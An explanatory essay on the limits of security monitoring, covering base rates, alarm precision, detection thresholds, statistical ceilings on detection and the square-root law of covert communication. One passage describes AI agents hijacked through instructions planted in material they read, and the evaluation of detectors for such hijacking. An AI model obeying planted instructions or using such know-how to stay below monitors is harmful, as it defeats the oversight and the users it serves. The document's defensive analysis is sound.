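# What Security Monitoring Can and Cannot Detect When an Attack Looks Normal

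## How detective controls work and three ways an attack can stay silent

Security monitoring means recording what happens on an organization's computers and networks and searching those records for signs of an attack. It is a detective control, which is a measure used to identify an attack during or after the event. A preventive control makes an action impossible or forbidden, whether or not anyone notices the attempt.

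A bank uses both preventive and detective controls. The vault door is preventive because it keeps a burglar out even when nobody is watching. The alarm on the door is detective. It doesn't stop anyone, so it is only about as useful as the guard or police officer who responds to it. The security writer Bruce Schneier draws the same comparison in *Walls Don't Work in Cyberspace* and argues that detection and response provide more security than extra prevention for the same money. In *Network Security. Its Not About the Technology* he adds that a detection system and an administrator with a pager don't amount to monitoring, just as a man with a bucket isn't a fire department. He was then chief technical officer of a company that sold monitoring, so his ranking of detection above prevention deserves somewhat less weight, but his point that detection needs an adequate response still holds.

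In *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tells managers to prioritize preventive controls over detective ones. Where a program has to change quickly and prevention is not feasible, GAO suggests strengthening the detective controls or running them more often.

Now suppose the burglar has the manager's key and the combination, and walks in at eleven in the morning. The key opens the door, and the alarm stays quiet because it responds only to force. Both have worked as designed. This is a clean attack, one whose recorded actions resemble permitted, ordinary activity. It therefore produces no failure signal, meaning an observable sign that something was refused, broke or departed from the expected.

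### From an action to a response

The usual official definition of intrusion detection comes from a bulletin by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007) describes it as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analyzing them for signs of possible incidents. An incident is a violation of security policy, or an imminent threat of one. The bulletin is based on NIST's longer *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), which still has no successor. NIST issued a draft revision in 2012 but never finished it, and has since retired the draft.

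The word "signs" matters in the definition because the software has only machine records to work from. A policy can forbid outsiders to use an employee's account, but those records don't directly show who is at the keyboard.

In a hypothetical case, Ruth handles claims at an insurance company. At 10:40 on a Tuesday, an outsider who has her password logs in as her, opens six customer files and copies the bank details.

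The login server writes a line recording the account name, the time, the machine's address and the successful password check. The claims system writes six more lines, one per file. Lines like these are telemetry, the records of activity that a system collects and a detector can read. In Radack's description of a typical installation, sensors watch the network and agents watch individual machines. Both send what they observe to management servers, databases store the events, and a console displays them to staff.

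Next, software compares the records with a set of rules or a statistical model and raises an alarm for a few of them. *Introducing the Funnel of Fidelity* (2019), from the security consultancy SpecterOps, describes millions of events being reduced to hundreds of alarms. An analyst then sorts the alarms into malicious, harmless and unclear. The unclear ones, by now in single or double digits, go to an investigator, who gathers context that the alarm did not contain. In Ruth's case, a phone call to her desk might settle it. Once someone has declared an incident, responders lock the account, establish how far the intruder got and remove whatever he left behind. The numbers are the consultancy's rough impression of its customers, but in general each stage works only on what the previous stage let through. If the claims system never recorded the file accesses, an analyst will not find them in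 the queue.

SpecterOps therefore counts an attack as detected only if it leads to some kind of remediation. A stored record that nobody looked at does not count, nor does an alarm that an analyst closed by mistake.

### Signatures, anomalies and an early hope

The rule or model in the middle of this pipeline can work in two ways. Signature detection raises an alarm when activity matches a known bad pattern, such as a file on a list of malicious programs. Anomaly detection raises an alarm when activity differs from what the system has learned is normal, such as when Ruth's account is suddenly active at midnight. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes signature detection as fast and efficient against known attacks but poor against unfamiliar ones. It notes that anomaly detection can in principle catch unfamiliar attacks, but it uses computing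 resources, and a system that learns what is normal can learn to treat an intruder's activity as normal.

The field began with anomaly detection. Axelsson traces it to James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultant's report for a customer whose accounting programs produced its audit records. The report proposed using such records to calculate each user's normal range for hours of work, session length, amount of data read and files touched. A session more than 2.58 standard deviations from the user's average would go on a list for the security officer, as would any combination of files that had not appeared before.

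One worked example shows the method and its weakness. For each of five users, the report counts logins in each hour of two days, about twenty days apart, and adds up the squared differences between the days. The scores are 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41, so a security officer would probably look into the users with 107 and 41. Those two kept less regular hours, but nothing in the example indicates that either was an impostor. According to the report, working at an odd time cannot be detected at all for a user who normally works at all hours.

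Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) turned the idea into a general design, based on the hypothesis that security violations show up as abnormal patterns in a system's audit records. The approach was attractive because it might catch people whom access controls could not stop. James P. Anderson Co. had predicted that, as those controls improved, audit records would become almost the only way to catch actions that were "authorized but excessive". Twenty years later, Axelsson still listed catching abuses of legitimate privileges that are hard to define in a policy as one of the promises of anomaly detection.

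The 1980 report that helped raise hopes for detection was itself more cautious. It ranked inside threats by how hard they are to find in audit records. The easiest to find is the masquerader, who uses someone else's identity. With the right password, "he is a legitimate user as far as the computer system is concerned", but his activity adds to the real user's, and the excess may show. A legitimate user who misuses his own access is harder to find, since there may be no excess. The report says that small amounts of such misuse, such as printing Snoopy calendars or extracting two extra records, would not be detected under any circumstance.

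Ruth's intruder is a masquerader, so the argument from excess applies to him. Suppose she opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of five. The 1980 threshold would then flag any day above about 53. If he stole 60 files in one day, the threshold would flag it. If he stole six, he would bring an average day to only 46, which Ruth sometimes reaches on her own.

### How to score a detector

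Five measures recur in the literature.

- The detection rate is the probability of an alarm given an attack.
- The false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm given harmless activity.
- The base rate is the share of all recorded events that belong to an attack.
- Precision is the probability that an alarm marks a real attack. Axelsson calls it the Bayesian detection rate.
- Dwell time is the number of days between a compromise and its discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions the security firm investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before.

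Detection rate and precision are easy to confuse, and vendors' customers have good reason to distinguish them. Detection rate is the share of attacks that trigger an alarm, while precision is the share of alarms caused by real attacks. Because attacks make up a tiny share of recorded events, a detector can catch nearly all of them even though most of its alarms are false.

Two of the measures, detection rate and dwell time, can also leave out clean attacks. Testers calculate a detection rate by running a detector against scenarios they already know to be attacks, so the rate covers only the kinds of attack they thought to include. Dwell time can be measured only for intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, so the median excludes intruders who were never found.

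### What a failure signal measures

Much everyday monitoring relies on signs of failure, such as a blocked file, a failed login or a crashed program. Each occurs because something got in the attacker's way. The scanner recognized the file, the guesser did not have the password, or the program could not handle the input it received. Because these signals record obstacles rather than harm, they can appear when an attack does no damage and be absent when it does.

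Errors and failed access attempts often cause no harm. In Radack's example, a user types the wrong address and so tries to connect to a system he has no permission to use. That can count as an incident under NIST's definition, even though the user meant no harm. Harm without any such sign is rarer and worse. GAO's list of information security risks includes users or attackers altering data "without visible evidence". Ruth's intruder is another example. His password worked the first time, the files opened, and nothing crashed.

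James P. Anderson Co. thought that records of failed logins would give security officers substantial warning of outsiders trying to get in by trial and error, and suggested an immediate report whenever failures from one connection passed a threshold. Most systems of the time kept no such records because they took up too many resources. The records could also expose nearly complete passwords when honest users made typing mistakes. Counting failures is a sound way to detect guessing, but it can't detect someone who already has the password, because they can log in without any failures.

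The same limit applies to anyone reading a security dashboard. If blocked files and failed logins fall by half over a year, the reader can't tell from the counts alone whether there are half as many attackers or whether attackers have started using working passwords.

### Three kinds of silence

When a company says its monitoring missed an intrusion, any of three things may have happened: no system recorded the action, a system recorded it but the record looked normal, or an alarm went off and nobody acted on it. An attacker can steal the same customer bank details in each case, but the fixes differ, and fixing one problem can make another worse.

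In the version with no record, the claims system is twenty years old and nobody ever connected its logs to the central store. The intruder's actions could have matched every detection rule the company has without raising an alert, because the rules had no data from that system. The hardest case in the 1980 report is similar: a clandestine user who has seized enough control of the machine to work below the level at which it keeps records. Many current intrusions also go unrecorded. Mandiant describes intruders operating from edge devices, the equipment at the boundary between a company's network and the internet, which typically lack standard telemetry. In other cases, the records existed but were routinely deleted. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy piece of malware, lasted 393 days on average, while a standard retention policy deletes logs after 90 days, so the evidence of how the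 intruder got in is gone by the time anyone looks.

The remedy is to collect more telemetry and keep it longer, but SpecterOps says security teams choose this too readily. It says its clients mostly had a decent base of telemetry already and rarely made full use of it.

In the version with a normal-looking record, the central store holds all seven lines. One shows a login during office hours with the correct password, and the other six show files of the kind Ruth opens all day. Of the three versions, only this one is a clean attack in the strict sense. Much of what security staff call living off the land, which means attacking with tools already installed on a system, also aims to leave a record that looks normal. Storing more lines like these would not help, because they would look normal too. The company needs another fact that distinguishes the intruder from Ruth. The 1980 report suggested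 comparing computer records with the log of who had entered the building. Without such a fact, the company needs a control that does not depend on noticing the attack, such as requiring a second proof of identity before the files open.

This case can be mistaken for a missing rule. SpecterOps describes a recurring exchange after simulated attacks, in which the testers explain what they did and a defender searches the logs and says, "yea we saw that… here is the event". The company had collected the record but had no rule to flag it. If the record differs from ordinary activity in some usable way, an engineer can quickly write that rule, and the attack was never clean. Otherwise, any rule will either miss the next attack or go off every time Ruth does her job.

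In the last version, the intruder's machine is new to the company's network, and the software raises an alarm about an unfamiliar device. The analyst sees dozens of these alarms a week, nearly all from staff with new laptops, so he marks it as false. SpecterOps found the same problem at several clients that had a rule for detecting Kerberoasting, a technique for stealing the passwords of service accounts through requests that resemble routine ones. The alarm had fired, but the analyst did not know enough about the technique to tell a malicious request from a harmless one.

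Axelsson expected this to happen wherever most alarms are false. He found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, who stop trusting a device that keeps raising false alarms. Triage by apparent severity can also lead analysts to neglect an important alarm. Mandiant warns that the routine malware alarms a busy team leaves for later now often precede something much larger, because the group that breaks in hands its access to a second group within a median of 22 seconds. The useful remedies for this kind of silence are better explanations attached to each alarm, more time for analysts and fewer false alarms. Writing more rules will lengthen the queue of alarms that analysts have to review.

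## Why rare attacks make most alarms false

The analyst who dismissed the alarm about the intruder's machine saw dozens like it every week, and nearly all were false. A more accurate detector often won't fix this, because harmless events so outnumber attacks that flagging even a tiny fraction of the harmless ones produces more false alarms than real ones. Overlooking this imbalance is called the base-rate fallacy.

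Axelsson introduces the problem with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. One person in 10,000 has the disease. If a million people take the test, 100 of them are sick, and 99 of those test positive. The test also comes back positive for 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which adds 9,999 false positives. A patient who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being sick.

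### Bayes' theorem for alarms

The same arithmetic works for a detector. The probability that an event is part of an attack and sets off an alarm is the base rate times the detection rate. The probability that an event is harmless and sets off an alarm anyway is the share of harmless events times the false alarm rate. Dividing the first probability by the sum of the two gives the precision. With I for an intrusion and A for an alarm, this is Bayes' theorem:

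P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Axelsson applies it to a small installation with a couple of dozen users, which he estimates would produce 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day and, based on an earlier study of system logs, ten affected records per intrusion. So 20 records in a million belong to an attack, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

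If the detector catches every attack record and flags only one harmless record in 100,000, then on an average day it flags 20 attack records and about 10 harmless ones, so precision is about 66%. At a more realistic detection rate of 0.7, it flags 14 attack records and the same 10 or so harmless ones, and precision is about 58%. If it catches every attack record but flags one harmless record in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day along with the 20 true ones, and precision falls to about 2%. Axelsson writes that by then "no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

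Before any alarm, the odds that a given record belongs to an attack are 1 to 49,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. For an alarm to be as likely true as false, the detector must therefore be about 50,000 times as likely to flag an attack record as it is to flag a harmless one. Raising the detection rate helps little because it can't exceed 1. Raising it from 0.7 to 1 multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies them by 100.

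Axelsson compared this requirement with three published evaluations of detectors, using the most favorable figure wherever the originals gave a range. The best detectors came close to meeting it, but several others, including anomaly detectors, had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. At those rates, between one in ten and one in a thousand alarms in his installation would indicate a real intrusion.

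### What a stricter detector gives up

Many detectors score each event and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms, but it also makes the detector miss more attacks, and some kinds more than others.

Suppose Ruth's employer has 200 claims handlers. The number of files each opens in a day follows a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of five. At the 1980 threshold of about 53 files, honest staff would set off roughly 250 false alarms in a working year. Raising the threshold to 60 files would cut that to one or two. The files an intruder steals are added to those the account holder opens for work, so his chance of setting off the alarm depends on how many he takes.

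| Files stolen in a day | Chance of an alarm, threshold 53 | Chance of an alarm, threshold 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 15 | 66% | 16% |
| 6 | 8% | 0.3% |

The new threshold is just as likely to catch a thief who takes many files. For a thief who takes 15, it removes most of the chance of an alarm, and for one who takes six, it removes nearly all of a chance that was already small. Attacks that look more like ordinary work get scores closer to those of ordinary work, so they are the first a team misses when it tightens a detector to give its analysts fewer false alarms.

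Signature rules often have no threshold to raise. A team that gets too many false alarms from such a rule adds an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular harmless activity. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) counted these changes over nine years in SigmaHQ, a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years after being added. Maintainers were no quicker to revisit an exclusion when its rule was the only one in the collection for an attack technique.

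The explanation Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest seems right. People review a rule when it goes off too often, and an exclusion stops the alarms that would prompt a review. They also accept that each exclusion may have been sensible when somebody added it. Their counts come from a shared collection, and a company may prune its own copy more carefully, but no alarm would remind it to.

### What silence proves

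Bayes' theorem also gives the probability that an event is harmless when no alarm goes off. In Axelsson's installation, with a detection rate of 0.7 and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a record that sets off no alarm has a 99.9994% probability of being harmless. This probability is high mainly because attacks are rare. Only 20 records in a million belong to an attack, so a record would have a 99.998% probability of being harmless even without the detector. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

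A more informative measure is how much the absence of an alarm changes the odds of an attack. When there is no alarm, the odds are multiplied by the share of attacks the detector misses, divided by the share of harmless events that don't trigger it. With a detection rate of 0.7, the odds fall to about three tenths of what they were, which is a useful reduction. If an attack sets off the alarm only as often as harmless activity does, the multiplier is 1 and the odds don't change.

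A company usually faces a mixture of attacks. Suppose its security chief thinks there is a 2% chance that an intruder is inside the network, and that the intruder is equally likely to be noisy or clean. The company's detectors would catch a noisy intruder within a month 90% of the time and a clean one never. Analysts investigate every alarm and correctly clear the false ones. After a month without a confirmed intrusion, the chance that someone is inside falls from 2% to about 1.1%, but the chance that any such intruder is clean rises from 50% to about 91%. Even if no new intruder could get in, more quiet months would lower the chance of an intrusion only to about 1%, because the detectors can't catch a clean intruder.

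How reassuring silence is also depends on whether it covers one record or a whole day. Axelsson assumes that his installation has two intrusions every day, so a day without an alarm means the detector missed both, even though any given record from that day is almost certainly harmless. A manager who hears that 99.999% of unflagged activity is safe therefore learns very little about whether anyone broke in.

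### Records, packets, sessions and users

The last example shows a weakness in Axelsson's calculation, which is that precision depends on the unit counted. His best detector flags all 20 attack records and 10 harmless ones a day, so its precision by record is 66%. If the two intrusions involve two accounts and the ten false alarms are scattered at random over two dozen people, the same detector flags the two right accounts and seven or eight wrong ones, and its precision by user is about 21%. Its precision by day is 100%, since every day has both an intrusion and an alarm.

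Axelsson switches units partway through. He groups the million records into 100,000 "events" of ten records each and applies the same false alarm rate to them, which gives one false alarm a day instead of ten. Precision doesn't change, because the number of attack events also falls by a factor of ten, but the analyst's workload looks much lighter. He concedes that he "somewhat skirted the issue" and that different detectors and intrusions call for different units.

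Axelsson's base rate was also a guess. If the installation had one intrusion a month instead of two a day, a detector that caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of about 3%. Two a day is plausible if every clumsy probe counts as an intrusion. But in an office with a couple of dozen users, even one successful intrusion a month by someone with a working password looks high, so his estimate of precision was probably too optimistic for those attacks.

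Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, reworked the problem using packets, the small chunks in which data crosses a network. He started with a 2011 figure of 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. He assumed a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of them, a rate he considered typical and perhaps generous for the machine-learning detectors of the time. Such a detector produces about 442,700 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check 12 alarms an hour, the organization needs about 36,900 analysts working at any moment, or about 147,600 in total across four shifts.

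Erbacher's calculation treats every flagged packet as a separate job, so the number shouldn't be read as a staffing forecast. One long file transfer can contain thousands of packets, and an analyst who has checked the transfer doesn't need to check each packet. He acknowledges that counting by session, meaning one whole connection or visit, is "less problematic". Still, the calculation rules out sending the raw output of such a detector to people, and it shows why a detector with an error rate of a third of one percent can be useless in practice, even though that rate sounds excellent in a research paper.

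Defenders of these detectors say that most false alarms are trivial and an analyst can skip them, but Erbacher objects that nobody has validated this. He wants researchers to study false alarms as closely as they study detections: what kinds occur, how alike they are and how easily software could remove them. He also wants them to stop reporting accuracy, the share of all events that a detector classifies correctly. In Axelsson's installation, a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.998% accurate, even though it would miss every attack.

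Counting by session doesn't solve the problem, as recent work on AI agents illustrates. AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients, and an attacker can hijack one by planting instructions in material it reads. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports tests of detectors on recorded sessions, most of them synthetic. One detector caught 77% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 19% of the others. In a test set where half the sessions are hijacked, its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, would be 80%. Precision would fall to 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each true one, if 2% of sessions were hijacked, and to 0.4% if 0.1% were.

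Published evaluations do little to reveal this problem. In the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none varied that share. Some also report a summary score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. The detector above scored 0.879 and would score the same whether attacks were half of all sessions or one in a million.

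Their results show that the false alarm rate, which Axelsson's formula treats as a single number, depends on how closely harmless sessions resemble attacks. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless ones that were hard to tell from attacks. With 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were of the difficult kind. Two organizations with the same detector and the same rate of attack could therefore see precision differ by as much as threefold because one has more legitimate work that resembles an attack.

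### How many false alarms people tolerate

Axelsson chose 50% precision, where half of all alarms are false, as the lowest at which a detector is still useful. He judged from the studies of plant operators that even this threshold was lenient.

Precision and false alarm rate are different measures. In Axelsson's installation, a precision of 50% requires a false alarm rate of about 1 in 50,000. Erbacher found papers using "false alarm rate" for at least four different quantities, including the share of attacks a detector misses.

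Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, later tested the 50% figure directly. They recruited 52 people from computing courses, mailing lists and a university's IT security office, and discarded one person's results. Each participant judged 50 simulated alarms about a user who seemed to have logged in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time between logins. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

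People in the 86% group took about 40% longer than those in the other group. For the median participant, only a third of the alarms they passed on for investigation were real, compared with 80% in the other group. But the median participant in the 86% group still passed on 86% of the true alarms, compared with 83% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. One participant in the 86% group reported passing on many more alarms than seemed to deserve it, to avoid missing a threat.

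That counts against the idea that analysts give up once half of their alarms are false, but it is weak evidence about what happens at Axelsson's 2%. The participants worked for less than an hour, with one true alarm in every seven, and seven true alarms per person is too few to detect a moderate decline. Layman and Roden point to an earlier experiment on phishing emails in which people missed more of the real ones, but only when 99% of the messages were harmless. Real analysts also face such queues for months, with much heavier workloads. The most cautious interpretation is that false alarms first take up time and money, and that analysts start missing attacks when true alarms become very rare or time runs out.

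### Waiting for more signals

Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008), in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, proposed waiting for a calculated time after an alarm before acting on it, instead of judging each alarm alone and immediately. They agree that acting on every alarm is expensive when few users are hackers, and that ignoring the alarms makes the detector worthless. The best waiting time is difficult to put into practice, so they also derived a simpler, short-sighted rule. In their simulations, this rule did better than several common policies, including ones that act after a fixed number of alarms.

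Waiting for several alarms can help when a single alarm is weak evidence. Suppose an intruder controls one account in 1,000, and a detector raises an alarm on 70% of days for a hijacked account and on 10% of days for any other. After one alarm, the chance that the account is hijacked is only 0.7%. Each further alarm multiplies the odds by seven, so the chance rises to about 5% after two days of alarms in a row, 26% after three, and 71% after four. A day without an alarm divides the odds by three. If the detector keeps a running tally of both kinds of day, the estimated chance for a hijacked account would typically take about a week to reach 50%.

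Hammar and Stadler (2021) later generalized this idea in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*. They modelled a defender who sees only alarm statistics and login attempts and has a limited number of countermeasures. The last countermeasure blocks all outside access, which shuts out customers as well as the intruder. They showed that the best policy is to act each time the defender's belief in an intrusion passes a threshold. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), Hammar proved similar results for a wider set of problems and explained how to update the belief with Bayes' rule after each new observation.

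These policies require estimates of how likely each observation is with and without an intruder. Hammar and Stadler estimated this by running scripted attacks in a replica of the network, so their figures hold for intruders who behave like the script. The tally in the made-up case also assumes that one day's alarm is independent of the next. Suppose Ruth gets a new laptop and the detector raises an alarm about it four mornings in a row. Related false alarms like these are easier for an analyst to dismiss together, but they are only one piece of evidence, and multiplying the odds by seven each day would lead the company to lock out an innocent employee.

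Waiting also gives the intruder time, and the wait grows quickly as the attack gets closer to normal activity. If the detector raised an alarm on 12% of days for a hijacked account instead of 70%, and still on 10% of days for other accounts, the tally would take about nine years to reach even odds that the account is hijacked. If the two rates were equal, it would never reach even odds.

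## What any detector can tell apart

There is an exact statistical limit on how well anyone can separate two kinds of activity using the records they leave. If a detector raises alarms equally often for hijacked and ordinary accounts, waiting longer won't help tell them apart. A better detector might do more with the same records, but only up to that limit, which may be low because the records may differ very little.

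### The ceiling on detection

Every detector divides the possible records into those that set off an alarm and those that don't. The gap between its detection rate and its false alarm rate depends on which records set off an alarm.

The total variation distance is the largest gap that any choice of group could give. It is 0 if attacks and harmless activity leave every kind of record equally often, and 1 if they have no kind of record in common. No detector can do better than the best choice of group, so:

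detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley give an equivalent version in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012). For the best possible test, the false alarm rate and the share of attacks missed add up to 1 minus the distance. To build that test, a security team would have to know exactly how often each kind of activity leaves each kind of record. In practice, the team has to estimate these frequencies, so its test will usually fall short of the limit.

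If the distance between attack records and normal records is 0.05 and the team can tolerate a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the detection rate is at most about 5%. With Axelsson's base rate of 2 in 100,000, at most about 9% of alarms are real attacks.

Even 9% is optimistic for most attacks. A detector could reach it if one attack record in 20 were of a kind that harmless activity almost never produces, and the other 19 looked ordinary. The distance would also be 0.05 if every attack instead raised a measurement that follows a bell curve by an eighth of a standard deviation. In that case, at the same false alarm rate, the best detector would catch fewer than two attack records in 100,000, and about one alarm in 29,000 would be real.

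The same problem arises with the thief who takes six files a day from Ruth's account. The distance between days with and without his thefts is 0.45. To achieve a gap that large between its detection and false alarm rates, the company would have to flag every day above 43 files. That would catch him on 73% of days but also flag 27% of honest days. The threshold of 53 files catches him on only 8% of days because it is high enough to avoid nearly all of those false alarms.

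More sophisticated software can't increase the distance. A risk score or a machine-learning model still flags some of the original records and leaves the rest, so the same limit applies. Additional information can increase the distance. Suppose claims staff log in only when the building's door log shows them inside, and the door log shows that Ruth was out during 40% of the intruder's sessions. The two logs together then give a distance of at least 0.4, and a rule that flags logins by absent staff would catch 40% of his sessions without any false alarms.

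### What the defender gains over time

Two kinds of activity that are almost impossible to tell apart from one record can be easy to tell apart from a million. Suppose an intrusion raises a measurement by 0.01 standard deviations in every record. As more records are averaged, this shift stays the same size, but the random variation in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The table assumes a detector that tests this average, with a 1% false alarm rate for the whole set of records.

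| Observations | Chance of detecting the shift |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% |

This supports an argument that the security writer Richard Bejtlich made on his blog, TaoSecurity. In *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), he calls it defeatist to think that some intruders are too crafty to detect, because intruders generally can't hide perfectly and forever. He accepts that short stays and small thefts are harder to detect, but points out that both are good for the defender.

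Suppose a thief takes one extra file a day through Ruth's account. The daily threshold of 53 files has less than a 1% chance of raising an alarm on any given day. But over 250 working days he takes 250 files, and a test of the yearly total with a 1% false alarm rate would catch him about 80% of the time. That test would also raise about two false alarms a year among the company's 200 claims handlers, and the thief would have had a year to use what he took.

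All of these figures assume that the company knows the normal average and that this average doesn't change. If Ruth's honest average could be either 40 or 41 files a day, a thief who takes one file a day could go unnoticed forever, because Ruth might open 41 files a day herself if she were slightly busier. With more data, the company could measure the average more precisely, but it still couldn't tell whether the extra file was stolen or part of Ruth's work.

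Radio engineers call this limit an "SNR wall" (SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio). In *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, Tandra and Sahai (2008) describe it for detectors that look for weak signals in background noise that isn't known exactly. Below a certain signal strength, these detectors can't be reliable however long they observe.

Office work has plenty of this kind of uncertainty. Staff take on new clients, storms bring in more claims, and a software update may open two files where the old version opened one. Comparing Ruth with her colleagues corrects for changes that affect everyone, but not for a change in her own duties. Busy days also tend to come in runs, so 250 days of records may contain much less evidence than 250 independent observations.

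### How much can pass unnoticed

The same mathematics can also limit the intruder. The most precise results come from the study of covert communication, in which a sender, Alice, tries to send Bob a message while a warden, Willie, tries to detect whether she is transmitting. Alice hides her signal in the random noise on Willie's radio receiver.

Bash and colleagues proved the square-root law. If Alice uses the channel n times, she can send a number of bits proportional to the square root of n while Willie's test does little better than guessing. If the number of bits grows faster than this, then as n increases, either Willie becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob can't read the message reliably. Four times as much traffic therefore hides only twice as many bits. As traffic grows, Alice can hide more bits in total, but their share of the traffic shrinks toward zero.

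The square root comes from how evidence adds up. When the signal is weak, each use of the channel gives Willie evidence proportional to the square of the signal's power. To keep his total evidence fixed over n uses, Alice has to reduce her power in proportion to 1/√n. The number of bits she can send per use falls at the same rate, so the total is proportional to √n. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) explains that a similar law holds for messages hidden in files, because both results rest on the statistics of hypothesis testing.

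A version of this applies to Ruth's company if her baseline is known and stable. Suppose the company tests her total over the whole period at a 1% false alarm rate. A thief can then take about 25 files in 25 working days, or 50 in 100 days, with a 9% risk of detection. To take ten times as many files at the same risk, he needs a hundred times as long.

A warden can tighten the limit by learning more about the background. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where Willie, the warden, knows everything he could physically find out about the channel and subtracts the public signals he can predict. The square-root law still holds, but the amount Alice can hide is proportional to the variance of the remaining noise, so halving that variance halves the amount.

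Their result assumes that Willie knows how strong the remaining noise is. If he remains uncertain about it, more hidden information can get past him, and in some models the hidden amount grows in direct proportion to n. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) gives another exception, in which the timing of a queue carries the messages. The law is therefore not a guarantee for an office network, where nobody has an exact model of honest behavior.

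The law also limits quantity, which is a poor measure of harm for many attacks. It offers some reassurance against someone trying to copy a whole customer database through one account over several years, but little against someone who needs a single password or wants to change one supplier's bank details. These smaller attacks can be over before there is any evidence to accumulate, so a control that doesn't wait for an unusual record, such as a random audit, may work better.

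### Whether one step is enough

In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009) argued that an intruder who gets inside leaves many signs of his presence, and the defender needs to detect only one of them to start a response. This reverses the well-known complaint that an intruder needs to find only one weakness, while the defender has to protect everything. Bejtlich added that larger intrusions are more likely to be noticed.

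If an intrusion has k steps, and the defender has a chance d of detecting each one independently, the chance of detecting at least one is:

1 − (1 − d)^k

Even if detectors have only a 10% chance of catching each step, they have a 65% chance of catching at least one step of a ten-step attack, assuming the chances are independent. For a two-step attack, the chance falls to 19%. An intruder who starts with a working password and the right permissions may not need many steps, so this kind of attack may be the least likely to be detected.

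The bigger problem is that the checks aren't independent. If an intruder logs in as Ruth, every later step also appears in the records as hers, so ten checks of whether her account has permission are close to one check repeated ten times.

Suppose that in one intrusion out of ten, the stolen account is obviously wrong for the job and all ten checks flag it. In the other nine, the account fits and no check flags anything. Each check still has a detection rate of 10%, but all ten together also catch only 10% of intrusions. In a milder case, each check has a 20% chance of flagging an intrusion in half of all intrusions and no chance in the other half. The average detection rate per check is still 10%, and the chance that at least one check flags an intrusion is about 45%.

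Dependence can also help the defender. If each of the ten checks catches a different tenth of all intrusions, together they catch every one. With a detection rate of 10% per step, the overall rate can therefore be anywhere from 10% to 100%, and a company can't determine its own overall rate without testing whole intrusions.

Each added check raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of ten independent checks flags 1% of honest sessions, about 9.6% of honest sessions will set off at least one. If each check flags 10% of intrusions, about 65% of intrusions will set off at least one. An intrusion is then ten times as likely as an honest session to set off any particular check, but only about seven times as likely to set off at least one of the ten. If the checks flag 10% of honest sessions too, about 65% of both kinds will set off an alarm, and an alarm will not help tell them apart.

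Bejtlich's argument is still useful as a reason to collect better evidence, which is partly how he meant it. He wrote that detection depends on how much the security team can see, which is often outside its control because other departments own the computers. The team can use his formula to ask for evidence that doesn't all depend on the same identity, such as the door log or a call to the customer whose bank details have just changed.

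### False readings that agree with one another

Researchers have studied this problem closely in electricity grids, where operators rely on meters for evidence. A control center collects more readings than it needs and uses them with a model of the grid to estimate quantities such as voltage angles. Software then calculates what each meter should have read if the estimate were right, and raises an alarm about bad data if the actual readings differ too much overall from those values.

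This error check works well for a broken meter, whose reading conflicts with the others. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that it can fail completely against false readings that fit the model, because together they describe a condition the grid could really be in. The estimate is wrong, but the mismatch that the check measures is exactly what it would have been without the attack. The total variation distance for this mismatch is therefore zero, and no threshold on the mismatch can reveal the attack.

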